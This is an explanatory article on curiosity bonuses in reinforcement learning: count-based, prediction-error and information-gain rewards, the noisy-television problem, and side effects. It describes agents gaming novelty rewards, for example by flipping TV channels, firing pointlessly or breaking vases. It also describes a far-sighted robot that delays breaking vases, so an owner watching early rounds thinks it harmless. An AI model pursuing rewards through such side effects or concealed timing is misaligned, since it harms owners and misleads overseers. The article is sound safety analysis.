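# Observation-seeking and world-altering novelty in curious agents

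## Two ways for a curious agent to find something new

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each time step, the agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward. The *state* is the complete condition of the environment at that step, including the contents of closed cupboards. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent's sensors report, such as what is in front of the lens for a robot with one camera. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed.

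Learning means improving the policy, which requires a way to score policies. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual score, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with the reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the score.

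The *task reward* comes from whoever set the task: points in a game, say, or a single 1 when a robot reaches the right door. A lone reward at the end of a long corridor is hard to learn from, because until the agent stumbles on it every policy scores the same. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, observe that learning usually fails where task rewards are this thinly scattered. A common remedy is to have the agent's own algorithm compute a second reward, for novelty or for learning. This is the *intrinsic reward*, or bonus, and an agent that earns one is a curious agent. The two rewards add up:

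r = r_task + w · r_intrinsic

The weight w sets how much novelty counts relative to the task. Aubret and colleagues note that a designer can set either reward's weight to zero, so an agent may run on curiosity alone. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the weight to shrink over time, and argues that the bonus itself should fade to zero once the agent has a good model of its surroundings.

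In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls a reward intrinsic if the algorithm computes it only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, with no access to hidden properties of the environment. An unfamiliar picture therefore earns the same bonus whether the agent got it by turning its head or by pushing something off a shelf, unless the observations themselves reveal the difference.

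### Four bonuses and a charge

Most curiosity bonuses belong to one of four families. A *count-based bonus* shrinks as the agent encounters the same state or observation more often. A *prediction-error bonus* rewards observations that the agent's model predicted badly. *Information gain* is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about a specified unknown, measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers were equally likely. A *change-based bonus* rewards the size or rarity of the difference between one state and the next.

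By 1960, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had already distinguished several variables that arouse curiosity. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) lists novelty, surprisingness, uncertainty and change separately among them. These four match the four bonuses fairly well. Novelty, for instance, falls with how often and how recently one has met a similar stimulus, which makes it close to a count. Change is the difference between two time steps in what acts on the receptors. It matches less closely, because a person can produce that difference by moving their eyes.

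Information gain resembles one form of human curiosity. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, study the desire for one particular piece of information, which ceases once the person has it. An information-gain bonus likewise gives no reward for revisiting a question the agent has already settled. A count-based bonus instead rewards anything unfamiliar, whether or not it answers a question.

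An *impact penalty* may counteract all of these. The designer subtracts it from the reward when the agent causes side effects in its surroundings. The penalty measures change against a *baseline*, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

### The window and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its way. Because the reward doesn't depend on the vase, the robot will probably knock it over. A curious robot has another reason to break the vase, since doing so produces sights and sounds that it couldn't get by looking at the vase intact.

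A curious agent can find something new in two ways. The first is *observation-seeking novelty*, where the agent earns a reward by perceiving or learning something, and could do so even if every object outside it ended up as it would have been had the agent done nothing. If the agent could not earn the reward under that condition, the reward is for *world-altering novelty*, which the agent earns only by changing the state of something outside itself.

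When a robot rolls up to a window for the first time, it sees a street it has never seen before, so a count-based bonus rewards it. A prediction-error bonus also rewards it if its model expected a blank wall, and it gains up to one bit of information if it was unsure whether it was raining. When it rolls away, the street, the glass and the room are as they would have been anyway. But if the robot earns its bonus when a standing vase turns into shards, and nothing else in the room would topple the vase, it has to break the vase to get the bonus.

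The comparison is with inaction rather than with the starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has a reason to resist all change, including natural events such as rain and the actions of other agents. Comparing with inaction also has problems. "Doing nothing" is far from passive for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box, and whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing depends on how the designer describes the state.

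Passing the test means that the agent could earn the reward harmlessly, not that it will. A count-based bonus for new images passes in any room with a window, but it rewards a new heap of shards as much as a new view, so once the views have grown familiar the agent can still earn more by breaking the vase. The result also depends on the environment as well as the reward formula. A bonus for differences between successive states requires no interference in a busy street, where things move by themselves, but in a still room the agent has to move something to earn it.

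### Three cases that blur the line

When a robot moves its arm to see around a box, it physically changes the arm's position, but roboticists mostly don't count this as changing the environment. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) classes moving a camera to a better vantage point as non-interactive, because the robot doesn't apply force to the environment or otherwise change the environment's state. *Interactive Perception* (2016) similarly distinguishes forceful interaction from actions that adjust only the sensing apparatus. The test likewise considers only objects outside the agent.

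A learning algorithm does not automatically distinguish a change in the world from a change in the agent's position. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a small grid world with a key and a door, where the observation is a grid of numbers in which 5 marks the key and 10 marks the agent. The designer wants to reward changes in the world, but bases the bonus on the size of the change from one observation to the next. Because the agent's position has the largest number, this bonus favours walking about over picking up the key.

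Moving to get a better view can also be risky because the agent's body takes up space. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review of systems that choose where to look, warns that a robot may approach a person to improve its view, or a drone may fly closer to an unstable structure. The review also raises privacy concerns, since zooming in or persistent tracking can gather information the task doesn't need. The test covers only what happens to objects, so a camera that reads a letter over someone's shoulder passes it but may still do harm.

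Sensing that damages the object being sensed is a harder case. In clutter, an object may stay hidden from every viewpoint a robot can reach without a collision, and Li and colleagues describe robots that push the obstruction aside, open containers or turn objects over. Robots also push and pull objects to infer mass, centre of mass and friction, which a single picture doesn't show. The robot acts only to find something out, but it can't earn the bonus without touching anything. Often it can put things back afterwards, and then the answer to the test is still yes. But a gripper may break an object while exposing its hidden side. The same information-gain formula can therefore be observation-seeking or world-altering, depending on which unknown the designer wrote into it. For example, a robot can learn a vase's colour by looking, but has to break the vase to learn its breaking strength. Li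 and colleagues recommend that future systems compare looking with touching and take the safer option whenever both would give enough evidence. This is sensible, but it doesn't help when only touching would give enough evidence.

An agent can also alter its own inputs. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its vision so that it finds none. Curiosity would instead favour more varied inputs. Suppose a robot can add random flicker to its own camera signal. Every object in the room stays put, so the test returns a yes, and a bonus for unfamiliar or unpredictable images may be high, although the robot has learned nothing about the room. The test checks only whether the agent left the world alone, not whether it learned about it. A similar problem can arise without tampering. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026),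 in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove for several standard bonuses that the policy with the highest reward can be one that collects varied observations and passes up evidence about the world.

This last case also depends on the boundary between the agent and its environment. A camera on the robot's head is part of the robot, but a security camera on the wall, whose pictures the robot reads over a network, is an object in the room, so painting over its lens alters the environment.

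### Acting on the world in order to know

Cognitive scientists found a version of this problem in people. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call an action *pragmatic* if its primary function is to bring the agent closer to a physical goal. An *epistemic* action is a physical action whose primary function is to improve cognition by reducing memory use, mental steps or the chance of error. Their evidence comes from Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows.

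At medium speed a piece falls one square every 150 milliseconds, so a tall piece takes about half a second to come fully into view. Players often rotated a piece before then, which exposed its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds early. They were more likely to do this when the visible part fitted several pieces and the column in which it appeared did not show which one it was. They were therefore probably not getting a head start on the final orientation, since they could hardly have chosen one before they knew what the piece was.

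Rotation also helped later in a piece's fall. Players could make a quarter turn on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimated that the same turn took 800 to 1,200 milliseconds to do mentally. The mental estimate is rough because it comes from a pilot test with three players, but the gap is large enough that there would still be a difference even if the estimate were well off.

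In the clearest but rarer example, players moved a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it straight to the bottom. They did this in about 1% of such drops. The detour takes the piece away from its intended column, so it cannot be progress towards the goal, but it lets the player check the column by counting squares from the wall. Players did this on higher drops, where a mistake was more likely. Intermediate players dropped pieces from about 13 squares up on average, and from about 19 after a detour.

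Moving a piece left and then back leaves the game physically as it was, but the player learns something new. Kirsh and Maglio conclude that a theory of planning should track pairs of physical and informational states, and that a move can improve either or both. They concede that this often makes it hard to prove why a player made a given move, because the same rotation may both help identify a piece and fit it into place.

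The distinction between epistemic and pragmatic actions sorts actions by purpose, while the window-and-vase test sorts rewards by what an agent must do to outside objects to earn them. The trip to the wall is epistemic, and the player reverses it. An early rotation is also epistemic, but if the player never turns the piece back, it lands in an orientation it would not otherwise have had. So an owner who knows that a robot acts only to gain information still can't tell whether it will damage the furniture.

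### Altered is not the same as irreversible

An action that alters the world may still be reversible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. The player can undo a push across open floor by walking around the box and pushing it back, but cannot get a box out of a corner.

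Designers have based penalties on both departure from inaction and irreversibility. Most of the approaches in *AI Safety Gridworlds* measure side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The paper also describes a reversibility regularizer, an extra term that discourages actions the agent cannot undo. The two penalties can give different results for ordinary events. An agent that leaves a door open departs from the inaction baseline, even though anyone could easily close the door. A robot that catches a vase after a cat knocks it off a shelf also departs from the baseline, even though it has prevented an irreversible event.

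The test of novelty agrees with the baseline, except that it considers only the state in which objects end up. A cupboard that the robot opens, inspects and closes counts as undisturbed. A cupboard left open counts as altered, and so does the broken vase, though the two are very different losses to the owner. They also reward a curious agent differently. If the bonus depends only on the size of a change, a robot can keep earning it by opening and closing the same door, but it can break a vase only once.

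## Counting states in a room of vases

The simplest count-based bonus needs only a table. The agent keeps a number N(s) for each state s, adds 1 every time it arrives there, and earns

r_intrinsic = β / √N(s)

where β is a constant that the designer chooses. With β = 1, the first arrival earns 1, the second 0.71, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Because the agent maximizes the sum of future rewards, it will also cross familiar ground to reach a state it has rarely met.

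The bonus uses a square root because, after N trials of the same action in the same state, the margin of error on the average outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore tracks how wrong the agent may still be. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman that uses this form and guarantees a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N has no such guarantee, because the agent may explore too little.

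### When no state comes twice

A table is little use to an agent whose input comes from a camera or a game screen. Almost every picture differs from every earlier one in at least one pixel, so almost every count is zero, even for a view that a person would call familiar. Bellemare and colleagues replace the table with a *density model*, a program that assigns a probability to any picture based on the pictures so far. They infer a count from how much that probability rises after the model trains on the picture once more.

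Call the probability before the new sighting ρ and the probability after it ρ′. If the model were simply keeping counts, with N̂ earlier sightings of this picture among n̂ pictures in total, the two probabilities would be

ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

These are two equations with two unknowns. The first gives n̂ = N̂/ρ, and putting that into the second gives the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

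Suppose one more sighting raises the probability of a picture from 2% to 3%. The pseudo-count is then 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 1.9, as if the agent had seen the picture about twice before. If the probability rises only from 2% to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196. When the density model is a table of frequencies, the formula returns the true count. Viteri and colleagues work out a similar case, a predictor that starts with one imaginary sighting of each of four labels, and get exactly N + 1 for a label seen N times.

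Pseudo-counts improve on a table because similar pictures share their counts. Bellemare and colleagues checked this on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The cars are in different places at each crossing, so the exact screen seldom recurs. The pseudo-count for "chicken at the top" was almost zero at the first crossing, but it still grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings. By the end, the chicken had reached the top 1,285 times, and the pseudo-count was only a fraction of that.

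Bellemare and colleagues also prove that the information gained from a picture is never more than 1/N̂. This ties counting to information gain, but the information is about which density model fits the stream of pictures, not necessarily about how the world works. In one environment that Viteri and colleagues analyse, an agent maximizing its count bonus over 64 or more steps skips the only action that would reveal whether an alarm will ever ring.

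### Montezuma's Revenge

Pseudo-counts became well known through a result on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Points are so rare that most agents before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues shrank each screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels and gave the agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 once N̂ reaches 1.

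After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than anyone had reported before. The learning algorithm and training setup also affected the score. An agent trained with another algorithm, A3C, and a bonus of the same form averaged 1,127 after 200 million frames, but only 143 when the training treated each lost life as the end of an episode.

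These scores are now dated, and count-based methods have developed since. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, a 2017 follow-up, examined whether a better density model leads to better exploration. More recently, researchers have applied counts to the reasoning of language models. *Count Counts* (2025) estimates visit counts through a simple supervised learning task because density models are slow and need a lot of computation. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) uses visit counts to measure how many different states the reasoning has covered.

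The game also shows that earning a bonus for new pictures can require altering things. To leave the first room, the agent has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. The next room is something new to observe, but the agent can't see it without taking the key and opening the door.

### Ten cells and three vases

We can count every state in a smaller example, a room with ten floor cells and three vases on shelves, each whole or broken. The vases take up no floor space, and the robot breaks at most one at a time. The full state consists of the robot's cell and the condition of each vase, which gives 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 states.

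A robot that only walks can reach ten of the 80 states, since the vases stay whole. If it also breaks the vases, it goes through four stages, with zero, one, two and three broken, and can visit every cell at each stage, for a total of 40 states. It can't reach the other 40 in the same life. For example, if it broke the left vase first, it will never see the middle one broken and the left one whole.

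If someone resets the room with new vases, the robot can break them in a different order, and it can visit all 80 states in three lives. In the first life, it visits 40 states by breaking the vases from left to right. Starting the second life with the middle vase and then the right adds 20 states, and starting the third with the right vase and then the left adds the last 20.

If the room has three doors that open and close instead of vases, the robot can reach every combination in a single life, so it can visit all 80 states without a reset. It could also close the doors afterwards and leave the room as it found it, but the bonus gives it no particular reason to. A robot that spreads its time evenly over the eight combinations has a one-in-eight chance of stopping at the one it started from.

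Suppose a life lasts 400 steps, β is 1 and the robot spreads its visits as evenly as it can. If it only walks, it visits each of ten states 40 times and earns a total bonus of about 113. If it also breaks vases, it visits each of 40 states ten times and earns about 201. With doors as well, it visits each of 80 states five times and earns about 259.

The robot may not start breaking vases straight away. Once it breaks a vase, it can no longer reach the states in which that vase was whole, so it loses any bonus left in them. A robot that plans over its whole life therefore makes about ten rounds of the room before it breaks the first vase, and an owner who watches only the early rounds will think it harmless. A short-sighted robot breaks a vase after one round, because a new state then earns 1 and the next familiar cell earns only 0.71.

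### One life or many

The designer also has to decide whether the counts carry over when the room resets. If they do, the bonus fades over many episodes, and so does the incentive to break vases. Until then, the bonus favors breaking them, because every episode begins with three whole vases and the states with whole vases become familiar first. If the counts restart from zero, the agent can earn the bonus for breaking the three vases again in every episode.

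Designers have good practical reasons to restart the counts from zero in each episode. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to navigate a series of rooms with lava for walls, giving them a bonus for reaching new positions. On a single fixed map, agents with lifetime counts averaged a task reward of 0.99, against 0.83 for agents whose counts restarted with each episode. When every episode had a new map, the averages were 0.00 with lifetime counts and 0.87 with restarting counts. The top left corner of one map counted as familiar because the agent had been to the top left corner of others. A robot that works in many different houses is in a similar position, so its designer has a reason to restart the counts in each house, even though this rewards the robot for breaking vases in every new one.

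### Positions, pictures and full states

So far the robot has counted full states. If it counted only its own position, breaking a vase would earn no bonus, since the robot is in the same cell before and after. But it would still have no reason to steer around a vase, and if one stood in the only passage to an unvisited cell, the position bonus would give the robot a reason to knock it over.

Counting camera pictures gives a result in between. Suppose the robot takes one picture from each cell, each vase appears in the pictures from two cells, and no picture shows two vases. Walking yields ten pictures, and breaking all three vases, in any order, adds six new ones, for a total of 16. If every vase were visible from every cell, there would be as many different pictures as full states. If all three vases stood in a closed cupboard, breaking them would add no pictures.

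| What the robot counts | Walking only | Breaking vases, one life | Breaking vases, across resets | Working doors, one life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pictures, as above | 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Full states | 10 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

A pseudo-count would probably change the middle row. The density model that Bellemare and colleagues used predicts each pixel from its immediate neighbours and multiplies the probabilities, so a few unfamiliar pixel values can make a whole picture improbable. In Freeway, the chicken takes up little of the screen, but its first arrival at the top still had a pseudo-count near zero. The agent could likewise receive almost the full bonus for a first heap of shards. Later combinations should bring a smaller bonus than under exact counting, because a model that predicts pixels only from their neighbours is hardly affected by whether shards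 on one side and a whole vase on the other have appeared together before.

Exact counting of real pictures also fails when every picture is unique. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera records moving trees, a clock and a television. Every count is 1, so the bonus is the same whatever the robot does. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) adds that early in training such bonuses tend to be high for random or uninformative states, which slows the discovery of changes the agent can control.

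Designers therefore usually count a summary of the state. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) turn each state into a short code and give the agent a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times that code has come up. The agent's score depends heavily on the choice of code. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 with a code computed directly from the pixels, 75 with a code learned by a neural network, and 238 with a code based on a simplified summary of the screen.

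### The same bonus with different things to count

The 2022 study by Henaff and colleagues comes close to testing the table above. It uses MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks in which each observation includes a map, a list of statistics and a text message. The agents used the same algorithm and the same kind of bonus, and differed only in what had to appear for the first time in the episode for the bonus to be given.

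Agents that counted the entire observation did poorly because the statistics include a clock, so no observation ever recurred. Agents that counted positions did very well on nine navigation tasks but failed all seven tasks that require a skill, such as using a wand or a potion. Agents that counted messages did well on the skill tasks and poorly on navigation. The 2023 study by Henaff and colleagues found the same split in a task where the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door. Counting positions did not solve it, while counting messages earned 0.97 with lifetime counts and 0.89 with counts that restarted. The game prints a message when a door opens, so counting messages gives the agent a reason to open doors.

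But it doesn't have to open them. In the original version of the skill tasks, which allowed 78 actions, the message-counting agents learned to try one pointless action after another. Fighting when no enemy is near produces "You attack thin air", and trying to pay a shopkeeper who isn't there produces another new message, but neither changes anything in the dungeon. Henaff and colleagues treat this as a failure of exploration and cut the list down to useful actions. An owner of vases might prefer this behavior, since the agent earned its bonus without disturbing anything.

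A count-based agent may therefore seek either kind of novelty, depending on what its designer chooses to count. A robot that counts positions can collect every first-visit bonus in the vase room without breaking a vase. If the robot applies the same formula to full states, 70 of the 80 first visits require at least one broken vase.

### Lava, ice and the agent's own safety

An agent can also make that choice through its own learning. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared three intrinsic rewards in a grid world with walls, lava and ice. Lava ends the episode, and on ice the agent can't control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner behind a bottleneck of walls and lava, and can reach a larger open area either by a short route across the ice or by a longer, more reliable one. It can step forward, turn left or turn right.

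The novelty reward was the negative logarithm of the current state's share of all visits so far. Unlike 1/√N, this reward does not fade over time. An agent that visits n states equally often keeps receiving log n per step, which is about 2.3 for the ten cells of the vase room and 4.4 for the 80 states of the room with doors, so it would have a lasting reason to open and close the doors. The information-gain reward was the expected change in the agent's prediction of an action's result. The third reward, *empowerment*, measures how much the choice of action determines the next state.

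In the first experiment, the state was the agent's position and heading. Each agent ran for 10,000 steps in five separate runs. The information-gain agent discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded with the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death.

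A second agent, based on a system called Dreamer, learned compressed states from pixels over a million steps on the same grid. Mantiuk and colleagues also trained it in four simpler grids, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. In those grids, the novelty version had the least varied observations and actions of all. It was counting its compressed states, and a few details of those states kept changing, so familiar scenes still registered as new. Such an agent might leave vases alone, but only because it could find novelty without going anywhere.

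The deaths in this study measure danger to the agent, not side effects. An agent that falls into lava doesn't change the lava, and none of the three actions in the grid moves or breaks an object. But a robot can smash a shelf of vases without being damaged. Judged by discoveries and deaths, the robot that breaks all three vases does better than the one that only walks, because it reaches 40 states instead of 10 and neither robot dies.

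## The noisy television and rewards for surprise

A count-based agent records what it has already encountered, whereas an agent with a prediction-error bonus uses a *forward model*, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. After each action, the agent compares the prediction with the actual observation, and its reward is the size of the error. It then trains the model on that step, so events it can learn to predict soon stop producing reward.

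Predicting every pixel is difficult, so designers usually have another network turn each picture x into a shorter list of numbers, its *features* φ(x). Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly with no reward but curiosity. The bonus was the squared error

r_intrinsic = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action and f is the forward model. This is a special case of a more general reward, the *surprisal* of the new observation:

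r_intrinsic = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to what happened next. If the model always predicts a bell curve of the same width around its best guess, the two rewards differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

Surprisal is easier to calculate by hand. With logarithms to base 2, the agent receives no reward for an event the model considered certain, 1 bit for an event with a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for one with a probability of one in a thousand. Information gain uses the same unit, but surprisal measures how unlikely an observation was, not how much the agent learned from it. Once the model has learned that a coin is fair, the agent learns nothing more about the coin from further tosses but still receives 1 bit for each one.

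A television can have the same effect. If it jumps to one of 30 equally likely pictures, the agent earns log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, for each jump, however familiar the pictures are. A count-based bonus would fade. Researchers call this the *noisy television* problem, in which the agent keeps earning a bonus from an endless source of unpredictable observations but learns nothing about the world.

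### An agent with a remote control

Burda and colleagues did not notice this problem in their games, so they built a test for it. The agent starts in a nine-room maze, in the room farthest from the goal. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it receives a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal. Agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

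The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features they tested, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. The experiment shows that the television is a serious distraction, but the paper reports the delay only as learning curves, with no success rate or other single measure of its size.

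OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a blog post about this work, compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine. The comparison is apt because the agent has to press the remote to get a new observation, just as a gambler has to pull the lever. Each press changes the state of an object outside the agent.

Changing the channel is a trivial change and easy to reverse. With 30 channels chosen at random, the original one comes back after 30 presses on average, so the agent can collect its bonus and still leave the television as it found it. By the window-and-vase test, this is observation-seeking novelty. A television that shows static by itself would meet the test more simply, since the agent would only have to stand in front of it.

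### Replacing the question

Noise can also come from the agent's own controls. A second paper by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), again used Montezuma's Revenge, but with a controller that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. An agent whose bonus came from a forward model's prediction error learned to move back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether the next step would take it across, so the error never went away. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

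The paper names four sources of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or training may fail to find the best model. Only a lack of examples indicates novelty. The proposed remedy, *random network distillation*, therefore gives the agent a different prediction problem, one with no randomness in the answer:

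r_intrinsic = ‖ĝ(xₜ₊₁) − g(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The target g is a neural network with random weights that never change. The agent trains a second network, the predictor ĝ, to match g's output on the pictures it has seen. That output has no meaning, but it is always the same for the same picture. The predictor can have the same architecture as the target, so the problem is never too complex for it. The remaining error mostly reflects how few similar pictures the agent has seen.

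Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, mixing in varying numbers of another digit, and its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number grew. The bonus therefore works much like a count of similar images. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player. OpenAI calls the method immune to the noisy television, but in 2025 *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still described robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

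Since the predictor receives only the new picture, random network distillation doesn't distinguish a new view from a new heap of shards. In the game, the agent often earned a large bonus by acting on objects. The bonus rose when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life, and rose most when it picked up a torch for the first time. After collecting all the points it could reliably get, the agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent rarely experiences them.

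The same game has an irreversible choice. The first level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. To reach the last room, which is behind two doors, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut. It seldom does, because opening the easier doors brings an immediate reward. The novelty bonus in these runs had a discount factor of 0.99, so novelty 300 steps ahead counted for only about 5% of its value. Unlike the far-sighted robot in the vase room, this agent makes its irreversible choices early.

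### Features that predict the agent's own action

Another repair keeps the forward model but changes the features. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so if it were rewarded for errors in predicting pixels, it would stay curious about the leaves forever. They divide whatever can change an observation into three groups: things the agent can control, things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver, and things it can't control and that don't affect it, such as the leaves. They want the features to cover the first two groups and leave out the third.

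Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* learns such features with an *inverse model*. This network receives the features of two successive pictures and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both the inverse model and the features to make the guesses more accurate. If the picture shifts to the left, the agent probably turned right, so the position of the walls is useful. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so they don't help and the features have no reason to include them. A forward model then predicts the next features, and the bonus is

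r_intrinsic = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction, sₜ₊₁ is the next state as the agent sees it, and η sets the scale.

To test the filter, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a 3D maze whose goal was at least 270 steps from the start. The agent with the module still scored perfectly. An agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. In a harder version without noise, where the goal was 350 steps away, the agent with the module succeeded in two-thirds of its runs, while the pixel-predicting agent never did.

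### What the filter leaves to be curious about

The filter removes the reward for things the agent can only watch and keeps the reward for things that respond to its actions. A falling vase was also hard to predict in pixels, so the incentive to break it existed without the filter. But the filter removes some of the harmless sources of reward.

Suppose that a robot has already learned what its room looks like. Under pixel prediction, watching the leaves outside the window earns it 5 per step and knocking over a vase would earn 3, so it stays at the window for as long as the wind blows. With the filter, the leaves earn nothing, and the vase becomes the best remaining source of reward. The filter has removed the distraction that kept the robot away from the vase, which shifts its curiosity towards world-altering novelty.

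This argument has limits. Turning and walking are also actions with visible results, so the features have to represent the agent's viewpoint. The first view of an unfamiliar room is hard to predict, so it still earns a bonus. Even the stars might stay in the features as landmarks, since they shift across the picture when the robot turns its head, although their twinkling should drop out. In the maze that Pathak and colleagues used, the agent could only move or stand still, and it explored corridors and new rooms out of curiosity. The agent should be pushed towards altering things later, once it can predict the results of its own movements and only the objects around it still respond in unexpected ways.

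Their experiments with Super Mario Bros. are closer to that situation. With curiosity as its only reward, the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it learned this because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game. On that account, killing an enemy was a way to see more, as opening a door was in Montezuma's Revenge. OpenAI's blog post reports that curious agents also have a more direct incentive. They typically find interacting with new objects rewarding because the outcomes are usually harder to predict than the rest of the environment.

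The filter also does little about the remote control. To recognize that the agent pressed the button, the inverse model has to detect that the channel changed, so the features must include some information about the screen. The forward model can't predict the next channel, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus. Burda and colleagues tested two kinds of features in their television maze, and the agents that used inverse-model features slowed down too. The filter therefore works best against noise that the agent can only watch, and may not remove noise that the agent causes.

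Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found a similar habit without a television. They trained agents in 3D mazes where the standard actions include firing a weapon. An agent using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. With no task reward, it scored 72 on a measure of the area it covered, while an agent with no curiosity bonus scored 191. When the researchers removed the firing action, the curious agent still scored only 87. It tended to stay close to walls with varied textures, probably because small movements change the view most there.

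A further test by Savinov and colleagues gives less support to a neat division between the two kinds of noise. They filled a quarter of the agent's view with random patterns. The average task reward of the agent with the curiosity module fell from 23.8 to 7.7 when the pattern changed by itself, and to 7.6 when it changed only in response to a special action. But the reward of the agent without curiosity also fell, from 27.0 to 11.6 and 9.8 respectively, so much of the drop came from the obstructed view. The patterns also stayed in view wherever the agent went, so it never had to choose between watching them and going elsewhere.

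The filter has another gap, in the second of the three groups. Training encourages the features to represent a car with another driver only if the car helps reveal which action the agent took. Burda and colleagues warn that such features may omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect. A robot might then have little curiosity about a person walking towards it, even though watching the person would be harmless and useful.

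### Paying for distance or for changed beliefs

Some ways of handling noise don't have this effect. Savinov and colleagues give a bonus only for observations that are more than a few actions away from everything in the agent's memory of the current episode, as estimated by a second network. Changing the channel takes one action, so the new picture gets no bonus. Their agent scored 475 for area covered, more than six times the score of the agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

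This rule also reduces the immediate reward for breaking a vase, since the shards are one action away from the intact vase that the robot has just seen. But the robot may still earn a reward later if it walks back across the room, because the distant view of the shards could be more than five actions away from any view in its memory. Opening a door to unexplored rooms would earn a lot more.

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, reward changes in the agent's beliefs. Their agent keeps a compressed description z of its hidden situation. Before each observation it has a probability distribution p(z), and after the observation it has an updated distribution q(z). The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

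r_intrinsic = D_KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)]

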